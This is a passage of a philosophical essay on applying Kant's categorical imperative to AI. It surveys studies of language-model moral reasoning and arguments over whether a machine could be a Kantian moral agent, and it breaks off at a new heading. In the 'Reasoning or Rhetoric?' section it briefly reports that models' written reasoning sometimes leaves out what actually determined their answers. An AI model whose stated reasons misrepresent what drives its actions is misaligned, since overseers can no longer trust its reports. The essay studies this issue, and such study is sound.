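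Hooker and Kim's autonomy principle protects only beings with coherent plans. They say explicitly that interfering with behaviour that has no coherent rationale does not violate autonomy. Only their other two principles, therefore, could protect an infant or a severely confused patient.

### What has changed since 2022

McDonald's doubts were reasonable when he wrote. At around that time, researchers at the AI company Imbue showed that simple rewordings of ethical scenarios could make the language model GPT-3 fail systematically. (People made even more errors on the same scenarios, but for different reasons, such as clicking on the wrong answer.)

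Several of his claims about what AI cannot do are out of date. He wrote that no machine could understand what an agent takes to justify an action, that even the most sophisticated systems had trouble with belief and rationality, and that imagining a universalised world was far beyond what neural networks did well. Current language models do all of these things in ordinary conversation. Asked what would happen if ambulances used their sirens on every trip, a model can explain that drivers would stop making way.

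None of the three seems to have answered McDonald in print, but Hooker returned to the subject in *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, a short paper in Nerode and Liu's workshop proceedings, *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024). McDonald takes from Powers the worry that rules with exceptions need a non-monotonic logic. The earlier papers suggest that a designer can instead write the exceptions into the reasons, as in "cross if no cars are coming". This works when the designer can list the exceptions in advance, but nobody could list everything that might make a lender distrust a promise.

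In the same volume, Henry Kautz describes how GPT-4 got a small logic puzzle about three houses wrong, and proposes letting language models pass such problems to a separate reasoning program. Kim and colleagues' proposal could use a similar arrangement, in which a language model predicts how shopkeepers or drivers would react and a logic program checks the plan.

McDonald's point about persons still holds despite better models. A language model can use the word "person" much as people do, but he notes that philosophers disagree about what makes someone a person. Kant's answer is the ability to govern oneself by moral rules, while Harry Frankfurt's is having desires about one's own desires. Peter Singer would count some animals as persons and exclude some human beings. A designer who wants a machine to respect persons still has to choose among these answers.

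## Language models asked to apply the categorical imperative

Hooker and Kim left it to human programmers to state an agent's reasons and work out what would happen if everyone shared them. A language model can attempt both in plain English. Sanwoolu (2025) proposes AI systems that would form a maxim before acting, test whether it could be a universal law, and refrain from the action if it could not.

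### A constraint without a moral agent

Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems are not moral agents but argues that her proposal doesn't need them to be. She compares them to a child whose parents forbid lying, and who may always tell the truth out of obedience without understanding why lying is wrong. The child's behaviour fits the principle, though Kant would not count the child as a full moral agent. In the same way, designers could constrain an AI system by Kant's rule without holding the system accountable for keeping it. She gives the same answer to philosophers who would exempt robots from duties.

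She relies on the formula of universal law because Kant's other formulas refer to humanity and rational wills, which are a problem for a machine. She thinks this loses nothing, since Kant regarded the formulas as equivalent. Korsgaard's examples suggest that it does lose something, because on Korsgaard's reading a language model that applied only the formula of universal law would permit some revenge killings and the lie to the murderer at the door, both of which the formula of humanity forbids.

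A language model's "maxim" is a sentence it generates about an action. That sentence may have little to do with why the model acts, so it is unclear what the model would be testing when it applies the categorical imperative.

### One oven, four maxims

In 2024 Sanwoolu tried the idea on Google's Gemini. She told it that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to imagine itself as a Kantian, state Harry's maxim and say whether everyone could act on it. She then asked for other possible maxims. In paraphrase, Gemini produced these four:

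- Harry will bake in an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy. This fails, because resources would run out.
- Harry will use whatever appliances he has, however inefficient they are. This probably fails, because innovation would stall and resources would run down.
- Harry will use this oven because he cannot afford a better one. This might pass or fail, depending on how one frames it.
- Harry will use this oven just this once and work towards something more sustainable. This is more likely to pass.

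Gemini had no information about why Harry used the oven, so it could not identify his maxim. It generated four maxims he might have had, and the verdict depended on which one it used.

Sanwoolu also criticises the reasoning. Gemini condemned the second maxim by listing the bad results of everyone wasting energy, which is a consequentialist argument. She thinks a Kantian would find a contradiction in the will, because Harry will often need the resources that universal waste would have used up. But a contradiction in the will yields only an imperfect duty, which leaves room for judgement in particular cases, while Gemini called Harry's baking unethical. The maxim may even pass on the practical reading, which Olson also uses, because Harry could still bake bread in an inefficient oven if everyone else had one, at least while there was enough fuel.

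This was one conversation with one model, which nobody had trained to apply Kant's rule. A current model might write a better Kantian analysis, but that prompt still doesn't contain enough information to identify Harry's maxim.

### How much belongs in a maxim?

The borrower in Kant's example could exploit this freedom. Suppose he describes his maxim as making a false promise when he needs money on the third of March and the lender is called Jan. If everyone acted on that maxim, hardly anyone would lie, and lenders would go on believing promises. The maxim passes because he has made it so specific that it fits only his own case. Leaving out too much detail causes the opposite problem, as it did for Olson's surgeon.

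Hooker and Kim's rule helps with tailoring because it requires an agent to state its reasons as generally as is accurate. A borrower who would have told the same lie on another day to another lender must leave out the date and the lender's name. Harry can include "just this once" only if he would behave differently next time. But the rule identifies the details that affect the agent's decision, which may not be the ones that should. A judge who never considers whether a conviction was fair can state his reasons accurately and still leave out the most important fact.

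The philosopher Jonathan Dancy uses a case like this against Kant. Dancy is a particularist, who thinks that the moral importance of a fact depends on the rest of the situation. In the example that Sanwoolu takes from him, each new fact reverses the verdict:

1. Causing someone pain is wrong.
2. If the pain is a legal punishment for a recognised offence, causing it is not wrong.
3. If the person punished was unjustly convicted, it is wrong after all.

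In classical logic these statements contradict each other as soon as someone is lawfully punished, because the first makes the punishment wrong and the second makes it not wrong. The default logic that Powers considered could handle such exceptions, but somebody would still have to list them. Dancy objects that Kant's test applies to a finished maxim and gives no instructions for writing one, so it doesn't tell anyone to include the unjust conviction.

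Barbara Herman answers that moral agents also bring what she calls rules of moral salience to the test. People learn these rules through moral education and use them to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, such as pain or deception. The rules do not determine what to do or how much weight each feature has. Someone who had learned them would notice the unjust conviction before forming a maxim.

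Sanwoolu likes that such rules can be taught, since an AI system might learn them too. But she doubts that Kant's text supports Herman's claim that they are grounded in the moral law. The rules also mean that much of the moral judgment happens before Kant's test is applied, because a machine that can notice deception, pain and injustice has already learned a good deal of morality.

Sanwoolu turns instead to Kant's account of judgement, which connects particular cases with general rules. Sometimes we have a rule and need to decide whether a case falls under it, and sometimes we have only the case and need to find a rule. She follows two recent interpreters, Nicholas Dunn and Sabina Vaccarino Bremner, who argue that moral judgement involves both.

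Her example is a promise to give Toby $5,000, made under duress. On Dunn's account, the person judges that the duress keeps this from counting as a promise, so the duty to keep promises does not apply. Sanwoolu finds it unclear which maxim the person should then act on. On Vaccarino Bremner's account, the person can also change the rule in response to the case. The person revises the maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress, then tests the new version, which Sanwoolu says surely passes.

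Whether the maxim passes depends on when it begins. It fails if the person decided, while Toby was threatening them, to escape by making a false promise. If everyone did this, people who make threats would stop accepting promises, and the trick would no longer work, just as with the false promise to the lender. But if the person promised sincerely and only later decided to keep the money, the maxim passes, because they could still keep the money if everyone did the same. A person with good judgement might know which description to use, but the account of judgement doesn't explain how to choose.

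### Can attention replace judgement?

Sanwoolu concedes that AI systems lack practical judgement, but she thinks the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, has a functional equivalent. Transformers use a mechanism called self-attention, which calculates how much the other words in a text should influence the network's representation of each word. In "Speak no lies", the word "speak" helps to identify "lies" as falsehoods, while in "He lies down" the word "down" points to a different meaning. Sanwoolu compares this to judgement because fitting a word to the right meaning resembles fitting a case to the right rule. She calls the result a simulation and doesn't claim that the model deliberates.

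Self-attention cannot by itself explain good moral judgement, because every transformer has it, including those that judge moral cases badly. What a model attends to depends on its training. Training on text prediction rewards a model for using whatever helps it predict, and a fact can matter morally without much affecting which words usually come next. We therefore have to test whether models pick out the morally relevant facts and give them the right influence on their judgements.

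There is fairly good evidence that language models can identify the morally relevant considerations in a case. For the benchmark *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote checklists of what good reasoning about each of 1,000 dilemmas should include. The models' reasoning covered only about half of the listed considerations. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Zhu and Lazar reply that nobody should expect one answer to mention everything. When they asked models to write their own checklists for 100 of the cases, the lists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points.

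When listing relevant facts, the much smaller Mistral 7B captured 85.7%, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models had to write an ordinary answer to the dilemma, Mistral scored 54.1 against the philosophers' lists and Gemini scored 71.9. Listing relevant facts seems much easier than using them, and Zhu and Lazar treat the two as different tasks.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how the details of a dilemma affect a model's moral judgment. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They then rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or make the people at risk members of the agent's family. Most of the changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break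 the rule.

The version that spells out the benefits draws attention to the outcome without changing it, yet on average it shifted the models' judgements most. In a survey of 132 people, it had the least effect, and making the victims family members had the most. Models do respond to context, as Sanwoolu hoped, but they respond partly to emphasis. A model with good judgement would have taken the hostages' lives into account without that emphasis.

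Sanwoolu proposes training a model to do better by having it observe a Kantian agent. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes behaviour and infers what the agent is trying to achieve. This is a poor way to learn maxims, because different maxims can produce the same behaviour. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. An observer couldn't distinguish him from one who does it out of duty.

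Her medical example has a different problem, which is that it hardly involves Kant's test. A doctor's maxim is to recommend a drug that treats the patient's diabetes without harming them, and the doctor must notice that another illness makes one drug dangerous. A model may well learn to do that, but it is using medical knowledge to apply a maxim that already forbids harm.

### Experiments on Kantian reasoning

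Few experiments test how models reason in Kant's way. The most direct is a 150-case part of *MoReBench*, with 30 cases for each of five moral theories. The models had to reason within a given theory, and experts wrote the scoring checklists from within that same theory. On average, the models scored 65.9% on Kantian ethics, 64.8% on Bentham's utilitarianism and 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics. The researchers suggest that the first two scored higher because academic writing discusses them more often, or because common training methods favour them.

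These scores, which another language model assigned, show that models can produce much of what an expert expects a Kantian to mention. They don't show that a model would reach the same verdict if somebody described the same act differently. Gemini didn't when the act involved the oven.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for inconsistency of this kind. They asked three small open models three differently framed questions about the same scenario, under one moral theory at a time. They then translated the answers into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and scenario. However, they used "deontology" to mean following established rules, so even their deontological cases provide little evidence about the formula of universal law.

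*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) covers more than 600 trolley problems and reports that advanced models gave more deontological reasons when the two sides were balanced and more consequentialist reasons when they were not. A Kantian should not drop a duty just because the numbers become lopsided, but the study classified the models' explanations and did not ask them to follow Kant.

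Economists use "Kantian" in another sense. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes agents based on GPT-4o playing economic games. The researchers fitted the agents' choices to a formula that includes a weight, κ, for the question "What if everyone acted as I do?" An agent with a high κ prefers the strategy that would give the highest payoff if both players used it. For example, it refuses to invest when investment by everyone would lower their joint welfare. The formula is easy to compute and useful for training, but it doesn't check whether universalising an action produces a contradiction. It judges the universalised world by its payoffs, which is how Mill misread Kant.

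Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, found that six OpenAI models scored lower on 100 moral questions when they had to keep to one moral theory. When the models reasoned step by step and could mix theories freely, their answers matched the benchmark's answer key 60.8% of the time. When they had to stay within one theory, the average across five theories was 53.4%. This drop doesn't show that the models applied Kant badly, because a strict Kantian would lose marks wherever Kant disagrees with ordinary opinion.

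### Experiments on moral reasoning in general

Other experiments don't mention Kant but measure abilities that any version of his test would require, such as giving the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two wrongs was worse, using examples such as disloyalty, unfairness and physical harm. A model that ranks harm as worse than unfairness and unfairness as worse than disloyalty should also rank harm as worse than disloyalty. The models' choices were consistent with a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets of questions. The model gave each preferred answer a probability of at least 90% in only 8 of those sets.

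Wasson and colleagues then reversed the order in which the two wrongs appeared. This changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging all the answers hid this effect and gave four of the five models a clear moral ranking. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may understate what these models can do.

Kant's test does not require a ranking of wrongs, so a Kantian need not worry much about the 24 sets that lacked one. The effect of the order of the options is more serious, because swapping two options does not change the maxim of either act.

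The wording of a dilemma can also change a model's verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judge 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with edited versions of those posts. Small edits, such as a different weather detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share as changed when the models judged the same post twice. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

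The instructions made an even bigger difference. When asked for a verdict in three different ways, a model gave the same answer each time in only 35.7% of cases. All four models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But the result about point of view is worrying for anyone who wants a model to write maxims, because a maxim is a retelling of what somebody did.

Kant's test also needs a connection between the reasons a model gives and the choice it makes. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) examined this in 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, using stories about two patients who need the same kidney. One has no history of harmful behaviour, while the other drank heavily, smoked, took drugs or ate badly. When rating the second patient's responsibility for the behaviour on a five-point scale, people averaged 4.42 and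 the models 4.43. Most people then gave the kidney to the first patient, but the models overwhelmingly chose to allocate it at random.

In this case the models' choices seem to match their stated reasons rather well. The models' answers also described allocating the kidney on the basis of behaviour as unfair. Blaming someone for drinking does not commit anybody to denying them treatment, so this is probably not a failure to act on a moral judgement. Extended reasoning widened the gap between models and people, which Hosseini and colleagues take as a sign of a stable moral commitment.

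*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. The researchers sorted more than 600 answers that 13 models gave to six classic dilemmas, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment up to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for people. Most models made choices that broadly matched their reasons, but some, including Llama 4 Scout, paired high-stage arguments with choices that the researchers associated with lower stages.

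That evidence is weaker than the kidney study. Language models assigned the stages, and Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, so a choice alone probably doesn't belong to any stage. Kasat and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models' written reasoning left out what had determined their answers. This is a deeper problem for Sanwoolu's proposal than inconsistency. If a system writes down one maxim and acts for other reasons, the maxim could pass Kant's test, but the result would have no bearing on the action. HERA had a similar weakness because it checked the goals on a list without establishing whether anyone was pursuing them.

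### Written rules in training

Developers more often try to guide a model's behaviour with written documents than by asking it to apply Kant's test. Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, describes two approaches. OpenAI's Model Spec combines guidelines for behaviour with statements of values and default rules. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used to train its Claude models, has a model evaluate its own answers against written principles. Fukui also compared bare rules, rules with reasons and descriptions of good character, and reports that their effects differed from model to model. But Fukui put these texts in the prompt rather than training models on them, and measured deliberation by counting phrases such as "if ... then", so the experiment gives little evidence of how a document used in training works.

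In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models using four constitutions, one of which was Kantian. It required the model to follow norms that everyone could consistently adopt, whatever the consequences, and never to treat persons merely as instruments. The other three drew on consequentialism, virtue ethics and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans.

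The researchers first had a version of the small model Mistral 7B, trained only to be helpful, answer harmful requests. A much larger model then criticised and rewrote the answers according to one constitution. Finally, the researchers trained the small model on the original requests paired with the rewritten answers.

With all four constitutions, the model became safer on a broad range of other requests, even when the harmful requests were all about harassment or all about illegal acts. Each model also tended to endorse statements that fitted its own constitution. One statement that fitted the Kantian constitution was about having a duty to follow certain moral rules without considering the consequences.

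A written moral outlook can therefore spread well beyond the examples used to teach it. But the small model learned from finished answers, and the experiment did not test whether it could universalise a maxim. In the sample that Del Pinal and colleagues print, somebody asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a shop. The rewritten answer is a refusal on the grounds that stealing would be "illegal and unwise", and Kant would have accepted neither as the reason theft is wrong.

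An absolute rule can have a Kantian form without a Kantian justification. Suppose a developer writes that a model must never help anyone make a biological weapon, however good the argument for doing so. This rule is deontological in form because it forbids a type of act whatever the benefits, and limits what the model itself does without requiring it to reduce the number of such weapons in the world. But the developer may have made the rule absolute for consequentialist reasons, because one mistake could kill millions and a clever user could talk a more flexible model into making one. A Kantian would instead have to show that the maxim of helping could not be a universal law, or that acting on it would treat the victims merely as means.

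A rule that a model must obey its developer or accept being shut down is further from Kant's idea of a moral law, however strictly it is worded. Kant held that a rational will gives itself the moral law, and Sanwoolu points out that rules encoded by a designer come from outside. Such a rule's authority would come from the people who wrote it, though it may still be an excellent safety measure.

A ban on deceiving users comes closest to Kant's ethics. It would stop HERA's care robot from lying to Mr Smith, and Kant's objection to such a lie would support the ban. But a company could adopt the same ban because customers abandon products they can't trust, just as Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices because it is good for business.

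## Vaucanson's automaton: why Kant would deny that a machine is a moral agent

Kant died in 1804, long before modern computers, but he did write about clocks and automata, usually to make a point about people. These remarks, together with his account of responsibility, make it fairly clear that he would not have counted a program that runs his test as a moral agent. It is harder to say whether his reasons exclude every possible machine.

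### The turnspit and the thinking automaton

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant asks how we can blame a thief if earlier events made the theft inevitable. Every event in time follows from what came before it, and nobody can change the past, so the thief apparently could not have done otherwise. Some philosophers answered that an act is free as long as its causes lie inside the person, in his thoughts and desires. Kant calls this a "wretched subterfuge", because a clock also moves its own hands without anyone pushing them. If human freedom were no more than that, it would be the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once someone winds it up.

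Kant borrows Leibniz's distinction between a material automaton, which matter sets in motion, and a spiritual one, which ideas set in motion. He thinks neither has the freedom that morality requires, so his point applies to software as much as to clockwork. A language model works with representations of words instead of cogs, but for Kant that would not make it any more responsible.

A few pages later Kant considers the worry that God, as the creator of everything, causes all our actions. If so, a person would be a puppet, or an automaton like those of Jacques de Vaucanson, a French inventor who exhibited a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck in the 1730s. Self-consciousness would make the person a "thinking automaton", but the feeling of acting spontaneously would be an illusion, because the ultimate cause of every movement would lie "in a foreign hand".

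Kant gives his imaginary automaton consciousness and still denies it freedom, so this passage bears on the view that a machine would become a moral agent if it were conscious. But he assumes without argument that Vaucanson's machines lack freedom, since his question is whether people are like them.

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant compares a watch with a living thing. One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't produce it, and a watch can't repair itself or make more watches. A machine has only the power to move, while an organism also has the power to form itself. This comparison is about life and has little to do with morality. A tree forms itself but has no duties, and a robot that built copies of itself would be no closer to having any.

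A note in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) is more relevant to current AI. Kant warns there that a being may have reason and still be unable to act on a maxim simply because it is fit to be a universal law. Even the most rational being in the world might need some incentive from its desires. It could work out with great skill how to satisfy them and never suspect that there was a moral law. A language model differs from this being in that it can state the moral law and discuss it at length, but its skill at reasoning doesn't show that the law moves it to act.

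### Why a programmed rule is not enough

To impute an action to someone is to treat them as its author and hold them responsible for it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant defines a person as a being to whom we can impute actions, and a thing as an object to which we can impute nothing. Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, start from this definition when they ask whether a robot could be a moral agent. Their argument and Kant's remarks on automata fit together as follows:

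1. We can impute an action only to a being that is its free cause.
2. A free being can act on a law that its own reason gives it, whatever it happens to want.
3. A machine's rules come from its programmers, or from training that they set up.
4. The machine therefore acts on somebody else's law, and we cannot impute its actions to it.

The link between freedom and self-legislation is central to Kant's ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* describes a rational will as free in the sense of being "the author of the law that binds it". Benossi and Bernecker contrast this Kantian autonomy with the definition in a standard AI textbook, which calls a robot autonomous if it can learn from what it perceives and doesn't depend completely on built-in knowledge. They don't think such learning makes a robot autonomous in Kant's sense, because a moral rule still comes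 from what their translation of Kant calls an "alien hand", whether engineers hard-wire it or the robot learns it from experience.

But "come from" could refer to where a rule originated or to what gives it authority. People don't invent the rule against false promises either, so its origin cannot be what matters. Benossi and Bernecker adopt an interpretation by Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek, on which autonomous beings give the moral law its binding force by making it valid for themselves, though they do not invent it. On this interpretation, a machine that followed the rule perfectly would still not be a moral agent, because it could not hold itself to the rule.

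Kant defines the will as the capacity to act according to the representation of laws. A stone falls according to a law of nature without having any idea of it, while an honest borrower keeps his promise because he has the idea of a law. Benossi and Bernecker say that robots seem unable to act from the idea of a law, but they argue for this only briefly. They write that robots follow their rules blindly, more like the stone.

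That is a fair description of HERA, which applies its one-line rule to whatever model it receives. It fits a language model less well, because a language model can state a rule, apply it to a new case and cite it when refusing a request. But even if the cited rule does produce the refusal, following a rule that one can represent is not obviously the same as holding oneself to it.

*Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Ulgen, 2017) lists the capacities a rational agent needs in Kant's theory: to understand and reason, to reason practically, to reflect and deliberate, and to set universal moral rules and be subject to them. Current language models reason well, plan, and review their own answers, which is evidence that they have at least some of these capacities. It is harder to show that they are subject to moral rules, because a system can plan well without recognising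 an obligation.

### Choice and temptation

Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, offer three arguments against a Kantian machine. One uses Kant's example of a shopkeeper whose fair prices conform to duty but are not motivated by it. The same is true of the actions of a machine programmed to be honest, so Manna and Nath call them amoral.

Comparing a machine to Kant's shopkeeper isn't enough to show that the machine is not a moral agent. The shopkeeper's act may lack moral worth, but he is still a moral agent, and we could blame him if he cheated a child. The argument also needs to show that a machine could never act from duty.

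Manna and Nath also argue that a programmer who encodes the categorical imperative turns it into a hypothetical one, because programs consist of "if–then" commands and hypothetical imperatives also have the form "if you want this, do that". But "if somebody asks you a question, do not lie" contains an "if" and doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The maxims that Kant tests contain conditions of this kind too. Manna and Nath have a better, related point, which is a version of the complaint about the foreign hand. If a company gives its robot a moral rule in order to please customers, the rule applies to the robot only because of what other people want.

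Manna and Nath's last argument relies on Kant's account of choice. Impulses determine what an animal does, but they only influence a human being, who can use reason to overrule them. A holy will, such as God's, necessarily wills what is right, so it makes no sense to tell it what it ought to do. "Ought" applies only to beings who can see what is right and still do something else. Manna and Nath think AI systems cannot be such beings because they are deterministic and cannot go beyond their commands or "perform randomly like sentient beings".

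Randomness would not help. Kant says that exempting a being's actions from causal necessity would hand the being over to "blind chance", which is no basis for responsibility. The claim about commands is out of date, since developers train a language model instead of writing out its responses, and it often does things that none of them specified. This would make little difference to Kant, because a cause can be unpredictable and still be external.

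In *Kant and the Question of Moral Judgment*, León reaches the same conclusion as Manna and Nath. León argues that AI systems lack transcendental freedom, the power to begin an action without earlier events determining it, and so act amorally. The article's exploratory experiments on how AI responds to moral dilemmas can illustrate this argument but cannot support its main premise, because Kant thinks nobody could observe transcendental freedom, even in a human being.

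In a 2009 essay, Powers presented the absence of temptation as an advantage. He described a Kantian machine that would feel no regret or moral conflict and never suffer from weakness of will, because it would always act according to its moral categories. He granted that it would have no free will, but suggested that moral reasoning may not require it.

Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, reply that this reverses Kant's view. Our inclinations lead us to argue against the strict laws of duty that reason gives us, until those laws suit our wishes. Kant calls this tendency a "natural dialectic". Someone who feels it and still chooses to follow the law is exercising autonomy. A machine without inclinations never makes such a choice, so Chakraborty and Bhuyan conclude that it has no will in Kant's sense, and that the people who design and program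 it are always responsible for what it does.

Kant's idea of a holy will is a problem for part of this argument. Kant credits God with a perfectly good will, though God has no inclinations to overcome, so a being can have a will without being tempted. Temptation is necessary only for having duties, since only a being who might do wrong needs a command to do right. This still counts against Powers's machine, because a being without duties is not a moral agent in the sense used here, but it doesn't settle whether a different machine could experience temptation.

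Benossi and Bernecker point out that robots can already have conflicting rules. A self-driving car might have one rule to protect human life and another to keep its passengers comfortable. But a program that gives each rule a weight and follows the heavier one does not seem to be tempted by comfort. It may lack the ability to ascribe desires to itself, which Jo argues in *Can AI Will?* that a moral agent must have. Jo argues that cognitive ability, in which AI already rivals people, is not the relevant condition. The car has a rule about comfort, but it does not want comfort or think of the rule as a desire of its own. Jo's condition would be difficult to apply to a language model, because the model can easily write "I want to help you", and somebody would have to establish whether the sentence reports a desire.

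### Schönecker's argument from moral feeling

Schönecker (2022), in *Kant's Argument from Moral Feelings*, accepts that a computer might run a universalisation test. He thinks it obvious that a computer has no Kantian freedom, so he looks for a further argument. He bases it on the feeling of respect, which many readers of Kant overlook because they see him as a pure rationalist.

On Schönecker's reading, we work out what the moral law requires by reasoning, but we know through a feeling that it binds us. Kant denies that anyone can prove the law's validity from something more basic. People are directly aware that the law is valid, and for beings with competing desires this awareness takes the form of respect. A being that could not feel respect might correctly calculate that the false promise fails the test, but it would not understand that it must therefore not make the promise.

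Schönecker then has to show that computers cannot feel. He uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves the room and sees something red. Schönecker infers that an experience is more than the physical and functional facts. He says that we know everything about what a computer is made of and how it works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one.

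The second half of that sentence doesn't follow from the first. If Mary's case shows that physical facts leave out experience, then a complete physical description of a computer would leave out any experiences it had, just as a complete physical description of Mary's brain would leave out hers. The thought experiment makes it harder to know whether a machine feels anything, so it doesn't support a confident "no".

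Schönecker considers the related objection that, since minds presumably evolved out of matter, one could perhaps also arise in a computer. He concedes that this is possible but thinks it very unlikely. He regards complexity as a precondition of consciousness, and writes that a computer is so primitive compared with a brain that we have no more reason to attribute a mind to it than to a sewing machine. The comparison fits current AI systems poorly, because they are enormously complex and even their developers only partly understand them. This weakens his argument, but complexity is at most a precondition of consciousness, so it is no reason to believe that these systems feel respect.

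The holy will is also a problem for him, because it is good without feeling respect. He answers that a holy being at least has a will, whereas a computer wills nothing because its states are not about anything. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute this claim. He adds that even a computer with feelings could not feel respect, because respect comes from reason, which is not physical. The argument from feeling then depends on the argument from freedom, which it was supposed to supplement.

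Schönecker is more cautious about the argument that a computer must lack judgement because it has only rules. The argument relies on Kant's claim that no rule can fully explain how to apply rules, since we would need another rule to apply that one. Schönecker declines to defend the conclusion because human judgement might itself consist of fast, unconscious weighing that follows rules we are not aware of.

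### Rational beings that are not human

Kant never explicitly rules out non-human moral agents, as Manna and Nath admit. In a passage they quote in a note, he writes that the moral law applies to all finite beings with reason and will. The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi concluded in 1974 that it is irrelevant whether a Kantian agent has a human body or a machine one.

Chakraborty and Bhuyan cite a paper by Colin Allen and colleagues for the claim that the categorical imperative is an imperative only for humans. The claim is true when humans are compared with God or the angels, who need no commands, but it would not exclude a robot that had reason and a will and could be tempted.

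So a machine's material cannot disqualify it from being a moral agent. But this reply establishes only that an artificial moral agent could exist if somebody built an artificial will. The note in the *Religion* explains why building a will is different from building a powerful reasoner.

### Determinism applies to people too

In Schönecker's summary of the argument from freedom, moral obligation requires freedom from natural causes, and a computer is not free because the laws of physics determine what it does. But Kant thinks that natural causes determine human behaviour too. He writes that if we knew all of a man's motives and circumstances, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse, and the man would still be free.

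Kant can say this because he distinguishes between things as they appear to us in time and things as they are in themselves. Causal necessity holds among appearances. The same man, considered as he is in himself, is not in time, so no earlier event determines him. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, but Kant's theory of freedom depends on it. If a predictable man can be free on this theory, we cannot deny that a machine is free just because it is predictable or obeys the laws of physics.

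Kant thinks that the man differs from the turnspit because he is free, and that he learns of his freedom through his awareness of the moral law. The thief knows that he ought not to have stolen, and so he knows that he could have refrained. Kant says that no excuse about bad habits or carelessness can silence the accuser within him. To apply this to a machine, we would need to know whether it has any such awareness, and we cannot learn that from physics.

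We also cannot tell from conversation whether a machine has a conscience. A language model has learned from human writing that includes confessions and apologies, so it would express remorse convincingly whether or not it felt any. We assume that other people have a conscience partly because they resemble us in so many other ways, and a machine resembles us much less. Kant's theory therefore gives us little reason to attribute freedom to current AI systems, but it doesn't prove that they lack it.

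The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a different reason to think that an agent can be responsible without being able to do otherwise. In an example that Benossi and Bernecker use, Black wants Jones to kill Smith and is ready to interfere if Jones decides not to. Jones decides on his own to kill Smith, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the killing, yet many philosophers hold him responsible for it. Benossi and Bernecker infer that robots might be morally responsible even if they are not free.

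If Frankfurt is right, Manna and Nath cannot exclude machines just because machines cannot do otherwise. But Jones is responsible because the decision was his and Black's plan played no part in it. If Black had secretly produced the decision in Jones's brain, most people would blame Black. A critic of machine agency will say that a programmer is in Black's position in that case.

### Made and taught by others

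People don't create themselves, and they usually learn their moral rules from somebody else. Kant says that virtue "can and must be taught". If a rule that came from outside could not be a person's own, children who were taught morality would grow up to be automatons.

Kant has an answer in the case of people. He observes that some children turn out badly despite an education that did others good, and that we still blame them. He thinks we could not do this unless we supposed that their choices come from a free cause of their own. Upbringing provides the occasion for learning the moral law, but each person has to adopt it. This fits the interpretation that autonomy concerns a law's binding force rather than its origin.

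In simple cases, teaching differs from programming because it appeals to a capacity for judgement that the learner already has to some degree. A child who is told why lying is wrong may later reject the explanation, or point out that the parent who gave it lies too. A programmer who writes "never output a false sentence" is not appealing to any such capacity in the machine.

Machine learning makes the contrast less clear. Developers now give models explanations as well as rules, and a trained model can criticise a principle it has learned. But training works by adjusting numbers inside the network until its outputs improve, and developers can adjust them again if they dislike the criticism. Parents also reward and punish children too young to understand reasons, but they cannot reset a child. A defender of Kant could say that training produces only the appearance of endorsement. To support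 this claim, the defender would have to say how a machine that really endorsed a rule would behave differently.

Being made by someone else does not rule out moral agency either. Kant thinks that God created human beings and that they are nevertheless free, because God creates them as things in themselves and does not cause their actions in time. An engineer cannot claim to do that, since she works in time on physical parts, but parents also produce a child through a physical act in time. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says we cannot comprehend how a physical act could produce a free being, yet he regards a child as a person from the start. So he could hardly insist that an engineer explain how a machine could be free.

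### Floridi and Sanders: moral agents without minds

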